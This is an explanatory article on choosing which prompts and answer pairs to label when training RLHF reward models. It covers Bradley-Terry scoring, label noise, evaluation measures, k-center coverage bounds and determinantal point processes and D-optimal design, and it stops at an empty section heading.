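# Choosing which prompts to label when training a reward model

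## What gets labelled and what a reward model learns from it

A reward model gives a numerical score to an answer to a prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and developers train the reward model until its scores agree with those people's choices. They then train a language model, such as a chatbot, to write answers that score well. The reward model replaces the human judges at this stage because the language model writes far more answers than anyone could read.

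Judges can compare answers for only a small share of a developer's prompts, so someone has to choose which prompts to label. One option is to pick prompts that differ from one another as much as possible, on the theory that a reward model is most reliable near examples it has already seen. Whether this works better than picking at random, or picking prompts the current reward model is unsure about, depends a lot on how the labels are made and how the reward model uses them.

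### From a comparison to a score

Each data point is a comparison, in which a judge sees one prompt with two answers and says which answer is better. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert explains that judges compare answers rather than write them mainly because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. The judge usually reads the two answers side by side and marks a preference on a scale. A five-point scale has a tie in the middle, while the eight-point scale used in some early work, including Anthropic's, forces a choice. Most of this detail is lost before training, because developers normally keep only which answer won. Both answers may be wrong, in which case the label records which one the judge found less bad.

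To turn such verdicts into scores, nearly everyone uses a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 as the logistic function $\sigma$ of the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

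Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. It does this by minimizing a loss, which for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual winner. Three score differences show how the loss behaves.

| Score of answer 1 minus score of answer 2 | Probability that answer 1 wins | Loss if the judge picks answer 1 | Loss if the judge picks answer 2 |
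|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

When answer 1's score is higher by 3, the model already gives it a high probability of winning. A label that confirms this barely changes the model, while one that contradicts it produces a large correction. This is why some labels are thought to be more useful than others. But an unexpected label may also come from a lapse in the judge's attention, and the loss is the same whether the label is correct or mistaken.

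The formula uses only the difference between scores, so any part of a score that depends on the prompt alone cancels when both answers share a prompt. The formula also assumes that one number per answer explains every verdict, which rules out circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course that accompanies the textbook, points out that real preferences can be circular, and that they also drift during labelling and shift with the framing of the question. The Bradley-Terry model treats all of these effects as chance.

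### What labels cost and how many there are

Human comparisons are expensive. The 2024 survey *Multilingual Large Language Models* repeats an estimate that the preference labels for Meta's Llama 2 cost about $8 million.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates that labelling one pair of Reddit summaries costs $0.67 with a person and $0.06 with GPT-4. These figures exclude the cost of training annotators or hiring experts. Lambert describes a six-week contract worth about $500,000 as one of the smaller ones, and warns that buyers should expect to throw out much of the data from the early weeks.

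Much of the work on selection is still tested on two human preference data sets. According to *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), one has 92,900 training comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, and the other has 161,000 from Anthropic's work on helpful and harmless assistants. The first was published in 2020 and the second in 2022.

Newer collections are much larger, and AI judges supply most of the labels. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million after curation. People took part only in the first stage, which accumulated about a million pairs, and language models and earlier reward models handled the rest. For *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) used sets of 60,000 to 272,000 prompts and had a language model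 do all the judging.

Preference pairs are now plentiful, but adding more of them does little by itself. When Liu and colleagues added 12 million uncurated pairs to their training data, the resulting reward model was no better than the one they had started from. In a smaller experiment, they filtered a batch of new pairs in different ways and compared the average benchmark scores. Filtering by AI judges alone raised the average by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Those AI judges predate the current generation of models, and stronger ones might narrow the gap.

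Careful human labels remain hard to get, and Melikidze and colleagues single out expert subjects and languages with little data as the most expensive to label. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) had 155,577 comparisons by users of Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers, but its curated set of sophisticated, domain-specific prompts held only 3,547. A rule that halves the number of labels needed saves a lot of money when the judge is a specialist, but little when an AI judge labels general chat at a few cents a verdict. Lambert notes that the balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, so outsiders cannot tell how far the leading laboratories still depend on human judges.

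### Prompt, answers and pair

"Choosing what to label" can mean choosing the prompt, choosing which answers to generate for it, or choosing which two of those answers to show the judge. Studies differ in which of these choices they examine, and a result about one may not apply to another.

Melikidze and colleagues keep the prompts fixed and test only the choice of pair. For each prompt, 30 language models each write an answer, which makes 435 possible pairs, and the method under test picks one pair for the judge. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) let the methods choose both prompts and pairs. In each round they draw 500 prompts at random, each with ten ready-made answers. Ten answers make 45 pairs, so there are 22,500 possible comparisons, and the methods choose from a random 20,000 of them. A method can take many pairs from one prompt and none from another. Shen and colleagues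 also try comparisons across prompts, in which the judge says whether an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to a different prompt.

In a third arrangement, the comparisons already exist. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, hid the human verdicts on the Reddit summaries and revealed each one only when a method selected that comparison. Their 92,858 comparisons contain only about 14,000 distinct prompts, so each prompt appears six or seven times on average, with different pairs of summaries. Selecting a comparison from such a collection determines the prompt, the answers and the pair at once.

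### Pools, batches and embeddings

The pool is the collection of unlabelled prompts and their candidate answers. The selection rule is the procedure for choosing which items in the pool to label next. In most experiments, researchers label a small starting set and train a reward model on it. They then repeatedly apply the selection rule to the pool, obtain labels for the chosen items, and retrain the model. Melo and colleagues started with 320 labelled comparisons and added 320 more in each of 75 rounds.

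Vendors deliver human data in weekly batches, according to Lambert, and retraining a large model after every verdict would cost too much. Developers therefore can't use each verdict to choose the next comparison, although in theory that would be more efficient. A rule that scores each comparison separately ignores the others in the batch. If one comparison gets a high score, its near-copies do too, and the developer pays for all of them before the first verdict can change their scores.

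Melo and colleagues found that BALD, a rule that favours comparisons on which several versions of the reward model disagree, picked some prompts repeatedly within a batch. Only about 70% of the prompts in a typical batch were distinct, and some appeared more than ten times in the first batch. The repeated prompts came with different summaries, so the labels were not duplicates. How wasteful the repetition was depends on whether a reward model learns more from new prompts or from new answers.

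Any rule that avoids near-copies has to measure how similar two texts are, which it does with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text, so that similar texts get similar numbers. Melo and colleagues use the numbers in the model's last layer at the end of the prompt as the prompt's embedding, and those at the end of the answer as the embedding of the prompt and answer together. Some rules use the prompt's embedding, while others use the difference vector, which is the embedding of the prompt with one answer minus the embedding of the prompt with the other answer.

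Embeddings also let the experiments run with less computation. Researchers freeze the language model, compute every embedding once, and in each round train only the head, a small network that turns an embedding into a score. The heads in the Reddit experiments had two hidden layers, and a run of 75 rounds took about a day on one graphics processor. Shen and colleagues used three hidden layers and could retrain on 10,000 comparisons in a few minutes.

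Training a small head on a frozen language model is convenient, but less realistic than fine-tuning the language model itself, as Liu et al. and Driss et al. both do. Fine-tuning changes the embeddings, so two prompts that start far apart may end up close together. A selection rule that does well with a frozen model may well do so under fine-tuning too, but much of the evidence on selection depends on assuming that it will.

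With a pool, a batch size and a set of embeddings in place, the main selection rules are easy to state:

- Random selection gives every item in the pool the same chance.
- Uncertainty sampling takes the items whose label the current model is least able to predict.
- Diversity rules look for a set with good coverage, meaning that the labelled items represent every part of the space the reward model will be used on; k-center selection, determinantal point processes and D-optimal design each measure coverage in their own way.

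### Two reasons for an even prediction

A reward model might give each of two answers a 50% chance of winning because it was trained on nothing like the prompt. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove, and here a few labels would be enough. The model might also give 50% because it was trained on many similar prompts and people are evenly split between the answers. This is aleatoric uncertainty, or noise in the labels themselves, which more data can't remove.

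A single reward model cannot easily distinguish noise in the labels from a lack of data, since both can appear as a predicted 50% chance that one response is preferred. A common remedy is to train several heads on the same data from different starting points. If every head predicts 50%, the likely cause is noise. If half predict 95% and the other half 5%, the average is still 50%, but the heads have learned different things, and a label would show which half is right. The method depends on the heads disagreeing where they lack data, which they do not always do.

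Preference data contains a lot of label noise. Melo and colleagues, citing earlier work, put agreement between human judges at 60% to 75% for this kind of data, compared with 50% for random labels. Some studies find higher agreement, such as *TaP* (2025), which reports close to 80% among people on a sample of 300 prompts, and above 90% among AI judges. High agreement among AI judges means that their labels contain less random noise, but the labels can still be wrong if the judges share a bias.

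Some of the disagreement comes from people changing their own answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated some of their comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 cases. Where their original preference had been slight, they did so in 17 of 29 cases, which is too small a sample to distinguish the result from chance.

Agreement rates also limit a reward model's measured accuracy. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes the standard assumption that a share $p$ of the population prefers answer 1 and each label comes from one person drawn at random. Two people drawn this way agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. If every comparison were equally contentious, 75% agreement would mean that opinion splits about 85 to 15, and 60% agreement would mean about 72 to 28. Under the Bradley-Terry model, those splits correspond to score differences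 of roughly 1.8 and 1.0. A perfect reward model, which always picks the majority's answer, would then match a single person's label 85% or 72% of the time.

People disagree more on some comparisons than on others, which further lowers the highest accuracy a reward model can reach. In the extreme case, where people are unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split on the rest, the best possible accuracy equals the agreement rate, 75% or 60%. An accuracy of 70% on human labels can therefore be close to the best possible, and one selection rule can beat another by less than the gap to 100% suggests.

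### How to tell whether a reward model is better

The simplest measure is accuracy on held-out comparisons (those not used in training), which is how often the reward model gives the higher score to the answer the judge chose. Accuracy ignores how confident the model was. Melo and colleagues prefer the average log-likelihood, which is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each recorded verdict. If all judges agree on a comparison, a model that gives the winner a 90% probability gets about −0.1 and one that gives it 60% gets about −0.5, though both count as correct when measuring accuracy. If only 70% of judges prefer an answer, a model gets the best average log-likelihood by predicting 70%. Always guessing 50% yields −0.69.

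Both measures use one pair of answers at a time, but a reward model in use has to rank many answers to the same prompt. To test this, Shen and colleagues rank 500 answers to each test prompt by the reward model's scores and again by true quality. They then compute Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. No human has ranked 500 answers to each of 2,000 prompts, so an existing reward model stands in for true quality and also supplies the training labels. This makes large, precise tests possible, but the target is itself the output of a neural network, which may make it easier to learn than human judgement.

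Best-of-N selection is closer to how developers use the scores. The language model writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the experimenter checks the quality of the highest-scoring one. Shen and colleagues set N at 500. Misranking mediocre answers against each other doesn't affect the result, but a single bad answer with an inflated score can spoil it, so a reward model can improve on rank correlation and get worse at best-of-N.

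Researchers only partly know how well these measures track one another. Melo and colleagues found a strong correlation between log-likelihood and best-of-N results, but in a toy problem where prompts and answers were single numbers between 0 and 1. For real reward models, Liu and colleagues found that a rise from about 80 to above 90 on RewardBench, long the standard test of accuracy, did not reliably bring gains on seven newer benchmarks. In a lecture, Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", since developers ultimately want a better language model.

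The remaining measure is accuracy, or log-likelihood, on unfamiliar data. Melo and colleagues chose all their training comparisons from Reddit posts and tested on 2,284 comparisons of summaries of news articles. Melikidze and colleagues test on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, and treat differences below 0.02 there as too small to count. These tests bear most directly on the case for diversity, because the rare prompts in the pool may be the closest training examples to test prompts that come from elsewhere. When the test prompts resemble the pool, a diversity rule has to improve on a random sample that already contains the common kinds of prompt in roughly the right proportions.

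## The case for k-center selection: no prompt far from a labelled one

A random sample of prompts can easily miss a rare kind. K-center selection is meant to prevent this. Given a budget of k labels, it looks for the k prompts that minimize the covering radius, which is the largest distance from any prompt in the pool to its nearest labelled prompt.

Sener and Savarese (2017) gave the best-known argument for the rule in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*. They were choosing images to label for a classifier, but in theory their theorem also applies to reward models, where each item is a comparison with two possible labels, one for each answer that might win.

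### A bound on the loss

A model's loss on new data equals its average loss on the labelled items, plus the gap between that and its average loss on the whole pool, plus the difference between the pool and new data. Sener and Savarese argue that large neural networks fit their training data closely and generalize well from a large pool. That leaves the gap between the labelled items and the pool as the part worth reducing. Write $\ell(x,y)$ for the trained model's loss on item $x$ with label $y$, $S$ for the labelled set, $n$ for the size of the pool, $C$ for the number of possible labels and $\delta$ for the covering radius. With probability at least $1-\gamma$,

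$$\left|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i,y_i)-\frac1{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}\ell(x_j,y_j)\right|\;\le\;\delta\,(\lambda_\ell+\lambda_\eta LC)+\sqrt{\frac{L^2\log(1/\gamma)}{2n}}$$

The square root allows for luck in the labels and soon becomes small. For a pool of 10,000 items, a maximum loss of $L=1$ and $\gamma=5\%$, it is about 0.012. The rest of the bound depends on four assumptions:

- The pool's items and labels are independent draws from one distribution.
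- The loss is smooth. It lies between 0 and $L$, and for a fixed label it changes by at most $\lambda_\ell t$ between two items a distance $t$ apart.
- The label probabilities are smooth. The probability $\eta_c(x)$ that item $x$ gets label $c$ changes by at most $\lambda_\eta t$ over a distance $t$.
- The model has zero loss on the labelled items.

The proof compares each pool item with its nearest labelled neighbour. Take an unlabelled item $x_i$ and a labelled item $x_j$ at most $\delta$ away. The expected loss at $x_i$ is the loss for each possible label, weighted by that label's probability. Replacing the label probabilities at $x_i$ with those at $x_j$ adds at most $\delta\lambda_\eta L$ for each of the $C$ labels. Replacing the losses at $x_i$ with those at $x_j$ adds at most $\delta\lambda_\ell$:

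$$\sum_c \eta_c(x_i)\,\ell(x_i,c)\;\le\;\sum_c \eta_c(x_j)\,\ell(x_j,c)+\delta\,(\lambda_\ell+\lambda_\eta LC)$$

The remaining sum is the expected loss at the labelled item, which is zero under the zero-loss assumption. Averaging over the pool and allowing for chance in the labels gives the theorem.

The number of labels doesn't appear in the bound, so an extra label tightens the bound only if it reduces the radius. In *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?*, Equilbey (2026) shows that the bound holds for any selection rule that uses no labels outside the labelled set, including random sampling, with whatever radius that rule achieves. k-center selection tries to minimize that radius directly.

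The proof uses only an item's own distance to bound its loss, so the average distance would give a tighter bound on the average loss over the pool than the largest distance does. The best reason for using the largest distance is that the last inequality holds for every item separately. The bound on expected loss therefore stays the same if prompts that are rare in the pool turn out to be common in use. The average distance can be small even when a few prompts are far from any label.

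### The greedy algorithm

Finding the smallest possible radius is computationally hard. *Faster Approximation Algorithms for k-Center via Data Reduction* (Filtser, Jiang and Li, 2025) reports that even getting arbitrarily close to it is hard in low dimensions. In practice, most people use a greedy algorithm that Teofilo Gonzalez published in 1985. It starts from any item, or from the items that already have labels, and repeatedly adds the item farthest from its nearest chosen item.

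Suppose six prompts lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 6, 7 and 12, the budget is three labels, and the algorithm starts at 0. The table gives each prompt's distance to its nearest chosen prompt.

| Chosen so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 12 | Next pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 12 | 12 |
| 0, 12 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| 0, 12, 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | none left |

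The greedy choice has a radius of 2, because the prompt at 2 is 2 away from the nearest label. The best choice, which labels the prompts at 1, 6 and 12, has a radius of 1. A random sample of three prompts leaves out the one at 12 half the time, and the radius is then at least 5.

The greedy radius is at most twice the best one. Suppose the algorithm has chosen $k$ items, and let $p$ be the pool item farthest from them, at a distance $r$ that is the greedy radius. Any two of the $k+1$ items formed by the chosen items and $p$ are at least $r$ apart, because $p$ was at least $r$ from the chosen set at every earlier step (its distance can only fall as the set grows) and the algorithm always picked an item at least as far away as $p$.

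Let $r^*$ be the best possible radius with $k$ centers. Each of the $k+1$ items lies within $r^*$ of one of the best centers, and since there are only $k$ centers, two of the items must share one. By the triangle inequality, those two are at most $2r^*$ apart. They are also at least $r$ apart, so $r\le 2r^*$. In the example, the prompts at 0 and 2 share the best center at 1 and are exactly 2 apart, so the greedy algorithm's radius equals the worst case, $2r^*$.

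For $n$ items with $d$ numbers in each embedding, the running time is proportional to $nkd$. Choosing 10,000 prompts from 100,000 with embeddings of 1,000 numbers takes about a trillion operations, which a modern graphics processor can do in under a minute. Sener and Savarese improved on the greedy solution with a slower exact solver that could also leave a few outliers uncovered, and found a small but significant gain in accuracy.

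### Noisy verdicts

Preference data violates the zero-loss assumption. The proof requires the model to have zero loss at a labelled item for every label the item could have received, not only the one it did. These conditions are equivalent when labels are deterministic. When labels are random, fitting the recorded ones is not enough, as Equilbey shows with a simple counterexample.

Suppose every label in the pool is decided by a fair coin flip, and each available model predicts a single label for every item. After one item is labelled, the model that always predicts its label has zero training loss. Neither the losses nor the label probabilities vary across the pool, so $\lambda_\ell$ and $\lambda_\eta$ are both zero. The bound therefore shrinks towards zero as the pool grows, even though the model is wrong on about half the pool.

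With the Bradley-Terry loss, the condition can't hold, because the model never gives either answer a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Suppose judges split 85 to 15 on every comparison, as 75% agreement would imply. Even a perfect reward model then has an average loss of 0.42, compared with 0.69 for guessing, and no choice of comparisons will lower it. If training forces the loss towards zero, the model fits the roughly 15% of verdicts that go against the majority and confidently prefers the wrong answer in those comparisons. The smoothness that the argument relies on then spreads the mistake to nearby comparisons.

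Defenders of k-center can reply that the floor of 0.42 applies to every selection rule, so it can stay in the inequality as a constant while the rest of the bound shrinks with the radius. This is a good reply as long as the reward model learns the right probability at each labelled comparison. That requires averaging several verdicts on the same comparison or on similar ones. These verdicts count for almost nothing under k-center, because a second verdict on the same comparison leaves the radius unchanged and one on a close neighbour usually barely reduces it. The problem is less serious for a reward model with a simple head, which averages out noise across the whole data set and not just among neighbours.

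### Small changes of wording

Suppose judges compare the same two answers, one plain and one technical, for the prompts "Explain vaccines to a child" and "Explain vaccines to a doctor". The prompts differ by one word, but the better answer changes. If 90% of judges prefer the plain answer for the child and 10% prefer it for the doctor, and the two comparisons are a distance $t$ apart, then $\lambda_\eta$ is at least $0.8/t$. With two possible labels and a loss between 0 and 1, the bound is informative only if it is below 1, so even one such pair requires a covering radius below about $0.6t$ across the entire pool.

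Equilbey measured how hard the requirement is to meet on images of handwritten digits, where labels have almost no noise. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest distance between two images of different digits. Even if the theorem is tightened to remove the factor $C$, its radius form can be informative only if the radius is below $\Delta$. To bring the radius below $\Delta$, greedy k-center had to label 54% of a pool of 1,297 images, and 88% to 93% of a pool of 2,000 images from MNIST, a standard set of digits, depending on which of eight distances it used. With the original constant, it had to label every image. Once the radius is below $\Delta$, copying the label of the nearest labelled image is correct for the entire pool, so the theorem's guarantee adds little.

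One defence is that the Bradley-Terry model supplies the smoothness by itself. If a score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, with weight vector $w$, then answer 1 wins with probability $\sigma(w\cdot z)$, where $z$ is the difference vector. The logistic function's slope is never more than 1/4, so $\lambda_\eta$ is at most $\lVert w\rVert/4$. But the model doesn't limit $\lVert w\rVert$, so this bound can be large. Going from 90% to 10% takes a change of 4.4 in the score difference, and if the two comparisons are close together, only large weights can produce it.

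A better defence is to choose an embedding in which the two prompts are far apart. Sener and Savarese measured distance in the last layer of the classifier they were training, so their distances changed as the classifier learned which differences mattered. Equilbey's results suggest that this helps. On MNIST images, k-center was less accurate than random selection when distances came from raw pixels. It was more accurate than random selection when Equilbey retrained a small network in each round and measured distances in its hidden layer, although the bound remained uninformative.

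Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues (2025), in *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature*, also stress that k-center depends heavily on embedding quality, and they recommend embeddings from large pretrained models. For preference data, I would also caution that an embedding that mostly reflects topic will put the child and the doctor close together.

### Many dimensions

To cover the pool, balls of radius $\delta$ around the labelled items must fill the region that the pool occupies. The volume of a ball in $d$ dimensions is proportional to $\delta^d$, so halving the radius multiplies the number of labels needed by about $2^d$. This factor is 4 in two dimensions, about 1,000 in ten and about $10^{15}$ in fifty. Language-model embeddings usually have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so by this estimate no affordable number of labels would noticeably reduce the radius.

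The usual reply is that real prompts don't fill the space. If they lie close to a curved surface of five dimensions, halving the radius takes about 32 times as many labels, however many numbers the embedding has. But compressing the embeddings does little to reduce the number of labels needed. Filtser and colleagues speed up the search for centers by randomly projecting $n$ points to a number of dimensions proportional to $\log n$. This works because the projection nearly preserves distances, so it nearly preserves the covering radius too. On Equilbey's MNIST images, going from all the pixels to 50 principal components reduced the share of the pool that k-center had to label only from 89.5% to 88.5%.

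The number of dimensions in the embedding is therefore a poor guide to how much k-center can achieve. A developer can find out before paying for any labels by running the greedy algorithm on the unlabelled pool and recording how quickly the radius falls.

### Two meanings of "core-set"

Sener and Savarese called their method a core-set approach, and many experiments list k-center selection as "Coreset". In an older and stricter sense, a core-set is a small weighted subset of a data set whose weighted loss is within a factor of $1\pm\varepsilon$ of the loss on the full data for every setting of the model's parameters.

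Weighted core-sets like these exist for logistic regression, which is what the Bradley-Terry model becomes when scores are weighted sums. Their size does not grow exponentially with dimension. *On Coresets for Logistic Regression* (2018) proves that a subset of size proportional to $\mu^3d^3/\varepsilon^4$, up to logarithmic factors, is enough. The quantity $\mu$ measures how nearly a linear rule can separate the two labels, and is large when the separation is almost perfect. Label noise keeps $\mu$ down, which makes small weighted core-sets easier to find, but it also undermines the argument for k-center.

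These results don't help decide what to label, because building the coreset requires the labels. In *Coresets for Scalable Bayesian Logistic Regression* (2016), each item enters the calculation as its feature vector multiplied by its label, +1 or −1. For a comparison between two responses, this is the difference between their feature vectors, with the sign set by the judge's verdict. The algorithm then estimates how hard each item would be to replace and samples the less replaceable items more often. *Coresets for Classification* (2021) reports that a later scheme of this type often far outperforms uniform sampling. These methods are useful for shrinking a labelled data set before training.

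### What later tests found

Sener and Savarese tested k-center on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and on images of house-number digits. k-center beat every alternative they tried, including random selection. Uncertainty sampling did worse than random, even when they let it use the true loss on each unlabelled image, which they attributed to near-copies within each batch. k-center's advantage was smallest on CIFAR-100, and they attributed this to the factor $C$ in the bound. *Adversarial Active Learning for Deep Networks* (2018), an early test by another group, also favoured k-center, which reached 98.0% accuracy with 1,000 labels in one experiment, against 95.3% for random selection.

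This advantage did not hold up in a later comparison. In *Towards Robust and Reproducible Active Learning Using Neural Networks*, Munjal, Hayat and colleagues (2020) trained 25 models per method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and found that no method, including k-center, differed significantly from random selection. Earlier papers had reported accuracies for random selection that differed by as much as 13 points under supposedly identical settings, so some of the published gains may have come from weak baselines.

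k-center also needs enough labels to work well. Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens*, studied a classifier that copies the label of the nearest labelled item. They proved that its error is at most the share of data farther than a chosen radius from every labelled item, plus the share within that radius of an item whose correct label differs. k-center covers all the data, so when labels are few it needs a very large radius, and many items then lie within that radius of items with different correct labels. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, k-center improved on random selection when they added 5,000 labels to an existing 5,000, but not when they added 1,000 to 1,000. For small budgets, they propose fixing the radius and covering as much of the data as possible. Bae, Noh and Sutherland (2024), in *Generalized Coverage for More Robust Low-Budget Active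 Learning*, let coverage fall gradually with distance instead of ending at a fixed radius, and report better results than existing methods on several image benchmarks.

Minimising the maximum distance to a label can increase the average distance. On the MNIST images, Equilbey found that k-center left the average image farther from a label than random selection did, because it used its labels on isolated images. Greedy k-medoids, which reduces the average distance instead, was more accurate than random selection on both digit pools under every distance measure tried. These results suggest that coverage is a useful goal but that k-center is a poor way to pursue it.

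Results beyond images are mixed. *A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning* (2024) reports the area under the learning curve for a set of news texts, where k-center scored 0.435 and random selection 0.450. In *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025) ran 28 implementations of selection rules on 92 data sets. Only rules based on the margin between the top two predicted labels beat random selection overall. Differences were mostly below 1%, and the ranking scored any run that exceeded a time limit as zero, which penalizes slow rules such as k-center.

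The best recent result for k-center comes from a 2026 competition on recognizing bird and whale calls (McEwen, Kurinchi-Vendhan and colleagues, 2026, *BioDCASE*). Entrants trained a small head on frozen embeddings, as many reward-model experiments do. With 1,536 numbers per embedding and a budget of only 500 labels, k-center scored 0.464, compared with 0.401 for random selection and 0.408 for uncertainty sampling. The dimension argument would lead us to expect k-center to fail under these conditions. Seven of the ten entries, all of which combined diversity with uncertainty, scored higher than k-center, with a top score of 0.507.

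The gain over random selection was large on recordings from the Sierra Nevada, where calls are sparse (0.531 against 0.374), and small on the whale recordings (0.477 against 0.465). The competition's score weights rare and common types of call equally, whereas accuracy on held-out comparisons weights each kind of prompt by how often it appears in the test set. K-center therefore has less to gain on held-out accuracy unless the test set has many prompts of kinds that are rare in the pool.

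## The case for maximizing a determinant: point processes and D-optimal design

K-center selection scores a set of labeled items by the distance from the farthest pool item to its nearest labeled item, so a second label close to the first barely improves the score. Determinantal point processes (DPPs) and D-optimal design score the whole set at once, using a number called a determinant. DPPs come from probability theory and D-optimal design from the statistics of planning experiments, but for choosing comparisons they are almost the same rule.

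### Volume as a measure of variety

Two arrows that start at the same point span a parallelogram. Its area is largest when the arrows are at right angles, and zero when they lie along one line. If the arrows are the rows of a matrix $Z$, the determinant of $ZZ^\top$ is the square of that area. The entries of $ZZ^\top$ are dot products, so for two arrows $u$ and $v$ at an angle $\theta$,

$$\det(ZZ^\top)=\lVert u\rVert^2\lVert v\rVert^2-(u\cdot v)^2=\lVert u\rVert^2\lVert v\rVert^2\sin^2\theta$$

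With three arrows, the determinant is the squared volume of a slanted box, and the pattern continues in higher dimensions. An item that is nearly a linear combination of the others flattens the box, even if it isn't close to any one of them. Checking distances one pair at a time can miss this redundancy.

A DPP turns volumes into probabilities. It starts from a matrix $L$ with a row and a column for each pool item, in which the entry $L_{ij}$ measures how similar items $i$ and $j$ are. It returns the set $A$ with probability

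$$P(A)=\frac{\det L_A}{\det(L+I)}$$

where $L_A$ keeps only the rows and columns of the items in $A$. The denominator is the sum of the determinants of all possible sets.

Suppose three items have embeddings $a=(1,0)$, $b=(0.8,0.6)$ and $c=(0,1)$, with similarity measured by dot products. The empty set has determinant 1, each single item has determinant 1, the three pairs have determinants that total 2, and the full set has determinant 0 because three vectors in a plane enclose no volume. These sum to 6, the denominator, so this DPP returns a pair a third of the time. A developer with a fixed budget would use a k-DPP, which keeps the same determinants but allows only sets of k items.

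| Pair | Dot product | Determinant | Chance under a 2-DPP | Chance if $b$ has a score of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, $b$ | 0.8 | 0.36 | 18% | 25% |
| $a$, $c$ | 0 | 1 | 50% | 31% |
| $b$, $c$ | 0.6 | 0.64 | 32% | 44% |

Random selection would give each pair a 33% chance. The last column shows how a DPP can also favour items that are valuable in themselves. Multiplying an item's arrow by a score $q$ multiplies the determinant of every set that contains it by $q^2$. With a score of 1.5 for $b$, the most likely pair changes from $a$ and $c$ to $b$ and $c$.

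With dot products, any set with more items than the embedding has dimensions has a determinant of zero, as the full set does here. One way to avoid this is to use a similarity that falls off smoothly with distance, such as $\exp(-\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, which gives any set of distinct items a positive determinant.

### Batches of questions for robots

Bıyık, Anari and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes*, first tested the idea on a toy classification problem. The data were 1,000 points in a plane, and the correct label depended on whether a point lay between two wavy curves. Each method chose 150 points to label. Over 100 runs, a DPP with equal scores, which selects for diversity alone, gave higher accuracy than random selection. A DPP with scores based on the classifier's uncertainty gave higher accuracy again. Taking the most uncertain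 points without regard to similarity did worse than the DPP with equal scores, because the chosen points were bunched together.

They then turned to preferences, where a robot shows a person two ways of doing a task, the person picks one, and the robot learns a reward from the answers. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) reports the fullest version of this experiment, with five simulated tasks that include driving a car and landing a spacecraft. The reward was a weighted sum of three to six hand-made features, such as speed and distance to the nearest car.

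For each task they generated 500,000 random pairs of movements. In each round they kept the 200 pairs whose answers would give the most information about the weights, then used a DPP to pick ten of them. For the DPP, they measured similarity between difference vectors and scored each pair by its expected information. After 60 questions (90 for the spacecraft), they compared the learned weights with the true ones.

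The DPP beat five other ways of choosing the ten in every task except the spacecraft, where a simpler rule did best. That rule repeatedly found the two most similar pairs and dropped the less informative one. Taking the ten most informative pairs, regardless of similarity, came last overall. Choosing in batches took about three seconds of computation per question, compared with 36 to 146 seconds when the program optimized each question separately.

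These results support diversity within a batch, but only among questions already known to be informative. The simulated users also never made a mistake. Biyik and colleagues tested their approach on ten people, but with the simpler rule instead of the DPP. The experiments used six hand-made features, while a language model's embedding has thousands of numbers.

### The information in a comparison

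D-optimal design starts from the reward model instead of from similarity. Suppose again that a score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, so that answer 1 wins with probability $p=\sigma(w\cdot z)$ for weights $w$ and difference vector $z$. How much a verdict reveals about $w$ depends on how sharply the log-likelihood curves as $w$ changes. Differentiating it twice gives $-p(1-p)\,zz^\top$, whichever answer wins. Adding these terms over the labelled set $S$, with the sign reversed, gives the information matrix:

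$$M(S)=\sum_{i\in S}p_i(1-p_i)\,z_iz_i^\top$$

Each comparison adds information only along its own $z$. If two answers differ only in politeness, comparing them doesn't help estimate the weight on accuracy.

With many labels, the errors in the estimated weights roughly follow a normal distribution with covariance $M^{-1}$. The plausible values of $w$ fill an ellipsoid around the estimate, and its volume is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\det M}$. A D-optimal design maximizes $\det M$, which minimizes this volume.

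The determinant is the product of the information along each of the ellipsoid's axes, so neglecting any direction lowers it. In two dimensions, splitting 20 units of information evenly between the axes gives a determinant of 100, while splitting them 19 to 1 gives 19.

D-optimal design also depends less on the embedding's units than k-center does. Stretching one coordinate can change which prompt is farthest from the labeled ones, but any invertible linear change to the embedding multiplies every set's determinant by the same factor, so the best set stays the same. The design still depends on which features the embedding contains.

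### The least certain prediction

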